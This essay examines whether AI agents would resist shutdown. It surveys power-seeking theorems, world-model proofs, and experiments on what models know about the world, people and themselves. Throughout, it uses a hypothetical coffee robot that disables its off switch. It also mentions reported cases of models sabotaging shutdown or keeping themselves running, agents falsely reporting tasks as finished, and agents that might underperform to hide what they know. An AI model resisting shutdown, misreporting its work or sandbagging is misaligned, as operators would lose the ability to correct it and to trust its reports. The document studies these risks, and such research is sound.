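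When Sia has more than two options or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds that she is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her desires, and actions that lead to more choices later. A bias towards one of *n* options means only that she has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. In one of his examples, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%, so Sia will probably not choose even the most likely option.

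None of these is a bias towards survival itself. A new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying. Gallow also imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if Sia can commit to a plan in advance, she is much more likely to play.

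The bias towards preserving desires matters more to an operator. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make her take the first prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires, so if we draw her values for the results independently from one distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. He doubts that it would go on to exterminate them, since people might also help it get what it wants.

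Gallow's results assume that knowing how much Sia likes one possible world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. Real goals probably violate this assumption. An agent that wants coffee will like most worlds with more coffee in them, and it may keep running in many of those worlds. For such an agent, the odds could be much further from even. Gallow concludes that we need evidence about which desires AI systems are likely to have.

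### Near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea of convergence than Gallow does. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, it can bring about. An agent that is off can't affect anything. If it stays on, it can usually get the same result by doing nothing, and has other options too. If so, staying on is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

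Tarsney says this is somewhat idealised, since most real choices close off some possibilities. For example, a robot that defies its operator by locking the door can still turn itself off later, but it can no longer bring about the outcome in which it obeyed. If it values obedience enough, it will accept the shutdown. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, the agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But an operator usually knows what the designers were trying to achieve.

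He also proves that we can't always predict which of two options agents will tend to prefer without knowing more about their goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, with the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one will rule out the bad one, because this makes a good result certain instead of 11/12 likely. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise its chance, because 3/12 is better than 1/9.

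This difficulty disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other option would serve any goal better. Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of getting such power than of agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

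He leaves open how often an agent would seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. We can calculate this for the robot with ten end states. Suppose rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a failed attempt to resist leaves the robot in a state worth 0. The share of reward functions that favour resisting is then 0.9 times the chance of success. It is 9% if that chance is 10%, 45% if it is 50%, and about 86% if it is 95%.

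A robot can have a 95% chance of keeping control of its own switch without anything near absolute power over the world. Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But an operator who wants the robot off and a robot whose goals favour staying on can't both control the switch. So convergence could be a good guide to how a system treats its off switch long before it is a good guide to whether the system would try to take over.

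### The narrower claim

In a paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad points out that an argument for catastrophe has to cover situations in which the agent's actions would cause one. But the claim that a system would resist its operator requires only that the system gains by staying on and gives too little weight to the operator's decision. The theorem suggests that designers can't expect a system to give that decision enough weight by accident, because in many environments most of the goals they could write down would favour staying on.

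Even if most goals favour staying switched on, it may not be hard to deliberately choose one that accepts shutdown. Only one code in 10,000 opens a four-digit lock, but someone who knows the code can open it easily. Designers know roughly which goals they want, but they have to instil them through training, and they can't simply inspect the finished system to see which goals it has.

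## Whether a capable agent can do without a model of the world

Whatever its goals, a system can plan around its off switch only if its world model includes the switch. If a system could become good at long and varied tasks without learning how its surroundings work, it might never learn about the switch, however capable it became. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can simply react to what it senses. Engineers have since trained many successful agents without building a model into them.

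Other researchers have tried to prove that a capable agent does need a model of the world. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But it defines "model" so loosely that a controller that does the same thing in every situation could count as one, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. They proved a clearer result, that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the probabilities that govern its environment, because an outsider can work out those probabilities from the agent's choices.

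### Depth and failure rate

The environment in their theorem is like the finite ones that Turner and colleagues used to study power, but without rewards. The agent has at least two actions, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A world model here is an estimate of *P* for every combination of state, action and next state.

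The agent receives its goals as instructions. A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several simple goals in a fixed order, and the number of parts is its depth, *n*. A composite goal offers alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot needs to know something about how likely each step is to work.

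The failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, though the proof uses only a small family of those goals.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the operator pauses Russell's coffee robot one time in ten when it leaves the kitchen. Each pause ends after a while, and the robot can go back and set out again. An experimenter wants to learn the chance of a pause from the robot's choices alone, so she gives it a goal with two alternatives:

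- It can first turn left, and then it must set out 25 times with at most *k* pauses.
- It can first turn right, and then it must set out 25 times with more than *k* pauses.

The robot can't affect the number of pauses, so its only real decision is which way to turn. The chance of at most one pause is 27%, so the best choice when *k* is 1 is to turn right. The chance of at most two pauses is 54%, so the best choice when *k* is 2 is to turn left. The experimenter raises *k* from zero, sees the robot switch at 2, and estimates the chance of a pause as 2/25, or 8%, compared with the true figure of 10%.

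Richens and colleagues proved that the error in an estimate of this kind has a limit:

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The experimenter's goal has a depth of 51, made up of the first turn, 25 departures and 25 outcomes. If the robot always does as well as possible, so that δ is 0, the limits are:

| True probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
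| 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be very competent without having learned about a rare event such as being switched off. If the operator pauses the robot only one time in a hundred, there is a 78% chance of no pauses in 25 departures. The best robot turns left even when *k* is zero, and so would a robot that thought pauses were impossible. The two would first choose differently at 69 departures, a depth of 139, where at least one pause becomes more likely than none.

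In the earlier example, a robot that valued the coffee at 1 disabled its switch if it put the chance of an interruption above 2%. If the true chance is 10%, the theorem guarantees that the robot's estimate is at least 4%, so a robot this competent would have learned enough to have a reason to disable the switch. If the true chance is 1% and the coffee is worth 100, the robot would still gain by disabling the switch, but it might not know this.

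The theorem still applies to agents that often fail. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent has a failure rate of 0.9, and the limit for a probability of 0.5 rises from 0.10 to 0.32. But if the agent has the same success rate on goals of depth 501, the limit falls back to 0.10.

### Agents that can stay ignorant

Richens and colleagues also proved that a myopic agent needs no world model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work at the next step, but not how likely. If all its actions have exactly the same effect, for example, any choice is as good as any other, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%, so an observer can't infer that chance from the agent's choices.

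An agent with a single goal also needs much less than a full model, even if it pursues that goal forever. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much you learn about an environment from seeing the best policy for one reward function. If all environments were equally likely beforehand, this amount is the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, or the answers to 46 yes-or-no questions. A complete description of the same environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

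A long task doesn't force an agent to learn a full model unless the agent can also handle many different goals. Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the original theorem unnatural. It's hard to imagine anyone giving a robot the goal of being paused more than twice in 25 departures. Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too, but they leave finding them to future research.

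### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the probabilities from each agent's choices. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the method still worked because they did well on average.

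However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but not that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They trained agents that never learn to predict the next state, only how much reward to expect after each action for each goal. They then searched for the world model that would best explain all these expectations.

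One of their agents controlled a simulated arm with two joints, and its four goals were all positions for the fingertip. The recovered model was very accurate and also covered the speed of the joints, which was not part of any goal. A new controller that the researchers trained entirely inside this model was close to the best possible at reaching a target speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better had more accurate models. The rank correlation between performance and model error was −0.98, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites.

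The arm's speed was not part of the goal, but it affects where the fingertip goes next, so the agent had to take it into account. A coffee robot might likewise learn about an operator who interrupts its errands, since the operator also affects the results without being part of the goal. But the arm's speed matters at every moment, while an operator might step in once in a hundred errands. Letcher and colleagues also studied small environments that the agent could observe completely, and their method works only for agents that learn the value of each action.

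### Having a model without planning

The theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a model of the world, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. The robot could choose its first turn from a huge table that lists the right one for every goal the experimenter might set. She could work out the chance of a pause from the table, so the robot would have a world model in the theorem's sense. But it would have no foresight, because it would only look up entries without comparing any futures.

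In a companion theorem from 2024, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that adapts well to changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. This theorem has the same limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that it leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents this causal model internally.

A lack of planning wouldn't necessarily help the operator. Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver ten coffees in a row without an interruption, and jamming the switch always works. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 0.9<sup>10</sup> of the time, or about 35%. If it jams the switch, it always succeeds. A robot with a failure rate below 65% on this goal must jam the switch at least sometimes, even if it only looks up its actions in a table and the planning was already done by whoever or whatever produced that table.

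This example also shows how narrowly the theorem defines competence. An agent is judged only on whether it achieves the stated goal, so a robot that respects its operator counts as a failure here. Designers who want a safe robot wouldn't train it to be competent in this sense at every goal. They might still train it to predict interruptions, for example so it could warn people that their coffee will be late.

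This method can also underestimate what an agent knows. An agent with a good model might plan badly with it. It might also choose badly on purpose to hide what it knows, so an operator couldn't rely on this method alone to find out whether a system is aware of its off switch.

### Permanent shutdown and hidden states

The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption matters because the proof relies on repeated attempts. An operator can pause a robot three times in 25 departures but can switch it off for good only once.

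The theorem also requires the probabilities to stay fixed. A real operator who catches a robot tampering with its switch will watch the robot more closely, which changes the chance of a shutdown. The theorem could cover this only if the state included the operator's suspicion, and the original version would also require the agent to be able to observe that suspicion.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original restrictions, extending the result to agents that choose at random between actions and agents that see only part of their environment.

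For agents that choose at random, the guarantee holds only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for its first turn would succeed at least half as often as the best agent without knowing anything about pauses. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. With a 10% chance of a pause and 25 departures, the limit on the error rises from 0.06 to 0.13 even if the failure rate is 0, so the guarantee no longer ensures that the robot has learned about pauses.

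The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 25 attempts. It needs knowledge only to decide the first turn. But the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, even the best agent might not need to know the true probabilities. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. His version still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it excludes permanent shutdown.

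*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets about observations and requires only that the agent does well on average. The agent can bet on what it will observe after a fixed sequence of actions, or take a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If a robot thinks it has a 90% chance of still running after an errand, it should choose that bet over a ticket that wins 85% of the time, but take a ticket that wins 95% of the time. The agent's probability can be estimated from these choices. With ten tickets whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an agent that makes no mistakes, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most 0.05. If bad choices lower the agent's success by an average of 1%, the limit is 0.15.

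Each of these bets is about a single run, so the robot doesn't have to recover and try again. This version therefore allows the shutdown to be permanent. But it applies only to agents that are good at bets about shutdown, and an agent could be good at many other things without being good at those.

### Whether the tasks involve the operator

In all these results, an agent has to learn only what its tasks test. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

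Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, apply the same idea to memory. They consider an agent that has to do well in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions at a point where they look the same, the agent has to remember something that tells them apart. It doesn't have to remember differences that never change what it should do.

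Suppose the coffee robot works in two buildings with identical kitchens, and an operator regularly checks the off switch in only one of them. A robot that values only coffee may do best to leave the switch alone in that building and disable it in the other, so it has to keep track of which building it is in. A robot that gives enough weight to its operator's decisions should leave the switch alone in both, so it can do its job without keeping track. Good goals therefore reduce what a robot needs to know about its operator, though they don't stop it from learning more.

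Partial models can also be more useful than full ones. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proved that an agent with general skills, such as picking up any block within reach, must have a model of the situations and actions those skills involve. This model can leave out everything else. In tests with robots handling objects on a table, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because the planner had fewer options to search. Designers who need only a fixed set of skills therefore have a practical reason to keep the model narrow.

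The theorem supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model. It also makes his view that today's systems lack foresight less reassuring to an operator. A system that can't predict consequences should fail at long and varied tasks, so one that succeeds at many such tasks in some environment has probably learned how that environment works, including the common ways tasks there go wrong.

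A system could come close to the threshold of strategic awareness if its operator often affects its results, because it might then have to predict what the operator will do. An agent that manages long computing jobs, for example, might have to predict when people will stop its programs or withdraw its permissions. If its operator never interrupts it and switches it off only after the last job is done, the agent doesn't need to learn about the switch to do its work, though it could still find out about it from something it reads.

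## How much today's systems understand of the world and of themselves

Experiments can show an operator at least part of what a particular system has learned, which a theorem about agents that succeed at many goals cannot. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some systems had badly confused models of the world and others had very good ones. The quality of the model depended largely on what the system had to predict in training and on how recent the system was.

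Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, say that a network can have a world model in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, someone can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. In the strong sense, the world model must also be consistent, affect what the network does, and help it in new situations.

Their best-known example is a small network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they edited this internal record of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal in the edited position, so it was using the record to make its predictions.

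Networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when researchers introduced possible but unusual detours. A street map reconstructed from their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and more encouraging ones to what the training data covered. An Othello network trained on random games passed tests of consistency, while one trained on championship games failed them. Championship games cover only a small share of the possible positions, just as taxi rides cover only a small share of the possible routes.

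### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new information. The test is based on the idea that people who understand how something works can usually extend a few examples correctly.

One of the simpler cases is a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network receives only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave the marker at position 2. The experimenter gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, briefly retrains the network on a few lists of moves labelled by their final position, and checks which labels it gives to other lists. If the network has learned that position is what matters, it should give those two lists the same label under any labelling. It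 should also tell apart lists that end in different positions. She repeats this with many random labellings, so a lucky guess makes little difference.

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a network they had trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The network predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had not been trained on, with an R² (a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. In Newton's physics, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers retrained the network on 100 small datasets whose labels depended only on these quantities. The retrained network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

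They also retrained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

force ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance altogether. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

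This result is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a correct theory. Kepler also predicted orbits very accurately before anyone had a law of gravity. The result is weaker evidence about large language models, because this network was small and was trained on a single task, using only coordinates.

When researchers retrained an Othello network to draw the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares. But the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. This suggests that the network had learned enough about the board to identify legal moves, rather than the full position.

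An agent could learn about its operator in the same way. It might predict the next interruption without knowing who causes it or why, like the coffee robot that mistook its shutdowns for an electrical fault.

### Giving agents a simulator

If agents predict badly, developers could give them a separate program that predicts for them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether nine models would use such a program well. The models were four from OpenAI's GPT series, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost.

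In some tasks the model had to act, for example by crossing a frozen lake without falling in or by pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so the model could try an action there and see what would happen. In other tasks the model answered questions about pictures, and a video generator produced an image of the view the model requested.

On the picture questions, some models used the simulator in under 1% of cases. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it in 0.2% of cases. On the tasks that involved acting, GPT-5 used it in 21% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 61% and Llama 4 Maverick in nearly all. Models misused about 15% of the predictions they received.

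Access to an exact simulator mostly didn't help with the acting tasks, though it should have. Average success fell for six of the nine models and stayed the same for another. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, GPT-5 from 47% to 48% and GPT-5-mini from 41% to 43%. GPT-5 gained more on the frozen lake, rising from 77% to 89%, but got slightly worse at finding its way around rooms.

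Models that consulted the simulator most often tended to do worse. They replanned after each prediction, and some got stuck in loops. When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem is deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. This does limit foresight, but a model that doesn't use a simulator may still predict results internally. GPT-5 never used the video generator and had the highest score on the picture questions. The models are also old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

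### Losing track

An agent that has lost track of the current state of the world gains little from knowing how the world changes. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) measures how much an agent can keep track of. In the main test, a language model moves objects between rooms and containers in a fixed order. After each action, it updates a written record of where everything is, and the researchers compare this record with the true state.

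The experiment varied the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions that each step depended on (1, 2, 4 or 6), with 100 runs for each of the 16 combinations. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and always failed with 20 or more. In a finer search with one condition per step, its success rate dropped at about 14 things. The drop came at about 10 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini.

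The record usually went wrong before the actions did. In Claude Haiku's failed runs near the drop, the record became unreliable before the first invalid action 78% of the time and at the same step the rest of the time. The median gap was two steps. The record was 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action and 39% accurate by the time of that action. Two other tests, with locked doors and with chains of software tools, gave similar results.

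Song and Cai compare this to water that suddenly boils. The comparison may be too strong, because they chose the main test after a pilot in which success dropped sharply. They also write that stronger models fail later, but GPT-4o mini lasted longer than the larger GPT-4o. None of the four models was among the best available when the paper appeared in June 2026. The order of events is more useful to know, because it means an agent can act sensibly on a record that is no longer true.

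An agent with faulty notes might, for example, keep working after its operator has told it to stop, because the notes no longer include that instruction. An observer could mistake this for resistance.

### Learning the rules by acting

The best evidence that systems have improved comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to explore to find out what the keys do and how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

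The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a language model can't rely on what it has read. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a program that tries everything at random scores badly even if it eventually wins. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports that two of these systems most often failed because they noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it. Both models also mistook the games for ones they had read about, such as Tetris or Breakout. In another game, Opus won the first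 level by luck, with a false theory about what a click did. It kept the theory in the next level and failed.

The scores then rose very quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Best score on the standard setup | Best score on any setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | under 1% | under 1% |
| July | 30% | 30% |
| September | 63% | 99.9% |
| November | not listed separately | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 achieved the July score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the previous record was 7.8%, and that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

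In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra did what Opus 4.7 had failed to do. Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and wrote its plans in a shorthand it had invented. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It showed very explicit foresight in a separate test with coding tools, where it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added programs for combat and for guards on patrol, and then wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

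The scores in the table's two columns differ because of memory. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while in the adapted setup it also keeps its earlier private reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup even at the lowest reasoning setting, but only 62.7% with the standard setup at the highest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

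So some of the earlier failures came from forgetting, which fits what Song and Cai found. But memory can't explain most of the rise, because Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 on the standard setup alone.

Some of the rise could also come from training on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, on purpose or by accident. The foundation kept the games used for official scores private, as it had with the earlier tests, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from those it had already made, so training on the public games should help less. Training on similar games also can't have helped every system equally, since ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to November 20, shows several smaller models still far behind, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%.

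ARC Prize points out that these games are closed and predictable, since the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The real world is more open and much less predictable. The games also let a player undo a mistake, but an agent can't learn about its own permanent shutdown by trying it, so it has to read about it or infer it from something else. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that the best systems can model an unfamiliar environment and plan with that model, but it doesn't show that the model would include an operator.

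### Mistakes about what is in front of them

The same generation of systems still misreads pictures that most people would find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception published in November, includes a picture of a person who faces the viewer but looks to the left. GPT-6 Astra answered in all three attempts that the person was looking at the viewer. So did three Chinese models, Seed-Evolving, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

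The benchmark's paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't estimate how common such mistakes are. It also warns that a wrong answer doesn't prove the system misperceived something, and that a system can answer correctly while misidentifying where the evidence is. Van Duijn and colleagues report similar trouble with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and cite 2026 research that found that many of these problems persist.

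Astra's results on the two tests are compatible, because a system can be excellent at working out rules from clear information and still misread a photograph. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 wanted to test reasoning and not perception, so it presents a simple grid. Misreading what it sees is a serious weakness in an agent that controls a robot. To touch its off switch unobserved, the robot would need to know where people are looking, but an agent that works through files and messages doesn't need to know this.

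### Training agents to predict results

Developers usually train agents by rewarding them for finished tasks, which teaches them what works but does not directly teach them what each action does. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) noted in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* that the training records already show what happened after each action. Their method rewards the agent in the usual way and also trains the same network to predict what it will observe after each action.

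They tested it on household tasks described in text and on shopping in a simulated online store. With one standard training method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 70% to 78% success on the household tasks and from 61% to 69% in the store. A model with 7 billion parameters improved by 3 percentage points on the household tasks and 4 in the store.

Some of the text in the records isn't worth predicting. A web page may contain product codes or random strings, and a network could waste its training on them. Lu and colleagues therefore weaken the signal from words to which the network assigns a very low probability. The usual method adjusts the network's score for the correct next word with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. Lu and colleagues use *p*(1 − *p*) instead, so for a word with a probability of 1%, the strength falls from 0.99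 to 0.0099.

This could affect what an agent learns about its operator. If a training record contained an unexpected notice that someone had stopped the job, the network would at first treat it much like a random product code. If such notices followed a pattern the network had begun to learn, the signal would get stronger. This is only what the formula implies, since none of the paper's tasks involved an operator who intervenes.

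In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to write down, before it acts, what it expects to happen and how likely its plan is to succeed. When they added this only at the end of training, the model learned to write predictions that looked plausible but were often wrong. It did better when they included summaries of what happened next in a much earlier stage of training.

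In the last stage, they rewarded the model for predicting events that then occurred and for giving accurate odds. The reward for the odds is

reward = *I* − (*q* − *I*)²

where *q* is the stated chance of success and *I* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that states 90% and fails gets −0.81, while one that states 20% and fails gets only −0.04. If it states 90% and succeeds, it gets 0.99. The model therefore does best by stating its real chances.

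The gains were modest. The full method averaged 50.6% across seven sets of questions that required searching for information, compared with 47.0% when the predictions came only at the end of training. On competition mathematics, the average rose from 28.0% to 29.5%.

These two experiments also show that what an agent writes can be a poor guide to its foresight. The model trained only at the end wrote predictions but was not good at predicting. The agents that Lu and colleagues trained had learned to predict, but while working they only chose the next action, so an operator who searched their output would find no signs of looking ahead.

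### What models know about people

To hide something from an operator, a system has to represent what the operator believes separately from what is true. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment that tested for this separation in two fairly small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The models read stories in which someone doesn't see an object being moved. Researchers could read from the models' internal activity both where the object was and where the character thought it was. Changing this activity changed the models' answers, so the models were using the information.

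Later research found that such representations get more reliable as models get larger, but small changes in wording that shouldn't matter can still disturb them. A model that correctly answers a question about someone's beliefs doesn't always act on that knowledge when nobody asks the question. Prompting it to think about the other person first often helps.

This gap between knowing and acting gives an operator only limited comfort. A message about a planned shutdown may prompt an agent to think about the sender, even if the agent fails to consider people in routine tasks.

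### What models know about themselves

Self-knowledge includes several abilities, and today's models are better at some than at others. The simplest is knowing what one is. A language-model agent often gets this from its instructions, which may describe it as an AI assistant with certain tools and a certain job. Its statements about its nature are poor evidence of anything deeper. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it. But an agent doesn't need deep insight to act on the belief that it is a program someone is about to stop.

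Predicting one's own behaviour is harder. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal. Another test found no evidence of such information. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

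Lindsey (2025) tested a model's access to its own internal activity more directly. He added to that activity the pattern that goes with writing in capital letters, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some but not all trials, it described an "overly intense, high-volume concept", which is hard to explain as a guess.

Models also give unreliable accounts of what caused their answers. When researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. People did something similar in classic experiments, confidently giving reasons for choices that had other causes.

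Knowing one's chances of success matters more for resisting an operator. In tests from 2022, language models could judge fairly well which multiple-choice questions they would get right. But training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate, and models that state their confidence in words are usually overconfident. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

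Overconfidence could make the coffee robot try to disable its off switch too soon. If it estimated its chance of success at 95% when the real chance was 50%, it would try, and it would fail half the time.

The evidence on whether models recognise tests is less direct. The ARC Prize Foundation checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of its earlier puzzle tests, in which numbers stand for colours. The prompt did not include the test's name or the colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still used the right colours, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had learned from data about the test.

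So a model can recognise the format of a familiar test without anyone naming it. The example doesn't show whether the model knew someone was testing it or whether it behaved differently as a result, and an operator would need to know both to rely on a safety test. It is still a good reason to avoid reusing published safety tests, since a model may have learned from them too.

### Kitchens and servers

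A robot in a real kitchen might have to learn about its operator and its off switch from cameras and experience, but an agent on a server could learn all it needs by reading a message that the administrator will stop the job at six unless someone deletes an entry from the schedule.

The gaps in today's systems therefore matter to different degrees:

| What the system is bad at | Robot in a kitchen | Agent on a server |
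|---|---|---|
| Predicting forces and movement | Matters a great deal | Hardly matters |
| Seeing where people are and where they look | Matters a great deal | Matters only if it relies on cameras |
| Keeping track of many changing facts | Matters | Matters if avoiding a shutdown takes many steps |
| Judging its own chances of success | Matters | Matters |
| Describing its own internal activity | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |

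Most of the failures that support LeCun's view of language models are in the first two rows. The failures in the third and fourth rows concern any agent, but they have more effect on whether an attempt to avoid a shutdown is well judged and successful than on whether the agent has a reason to make one. Deleting one entry from a schedule takes only one or two steps, so an agent that loses track of 20 objects could still do it.

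An agent may not even need to be good at working out unfamiliar rules. The research assistant that kept itself running in the *SurvAIval* experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In July 2026, the later Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored only 10.3% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made up of grid puzzles, while the best models scored above 90%. The assistant could read what a shutdown was and what effect it would have, so it didn't have to work out either.

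## Whether today's systems act to keep themselves running

In 2025, AI safety researchers reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown so they could finish a series of maths problems. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment to find out why.

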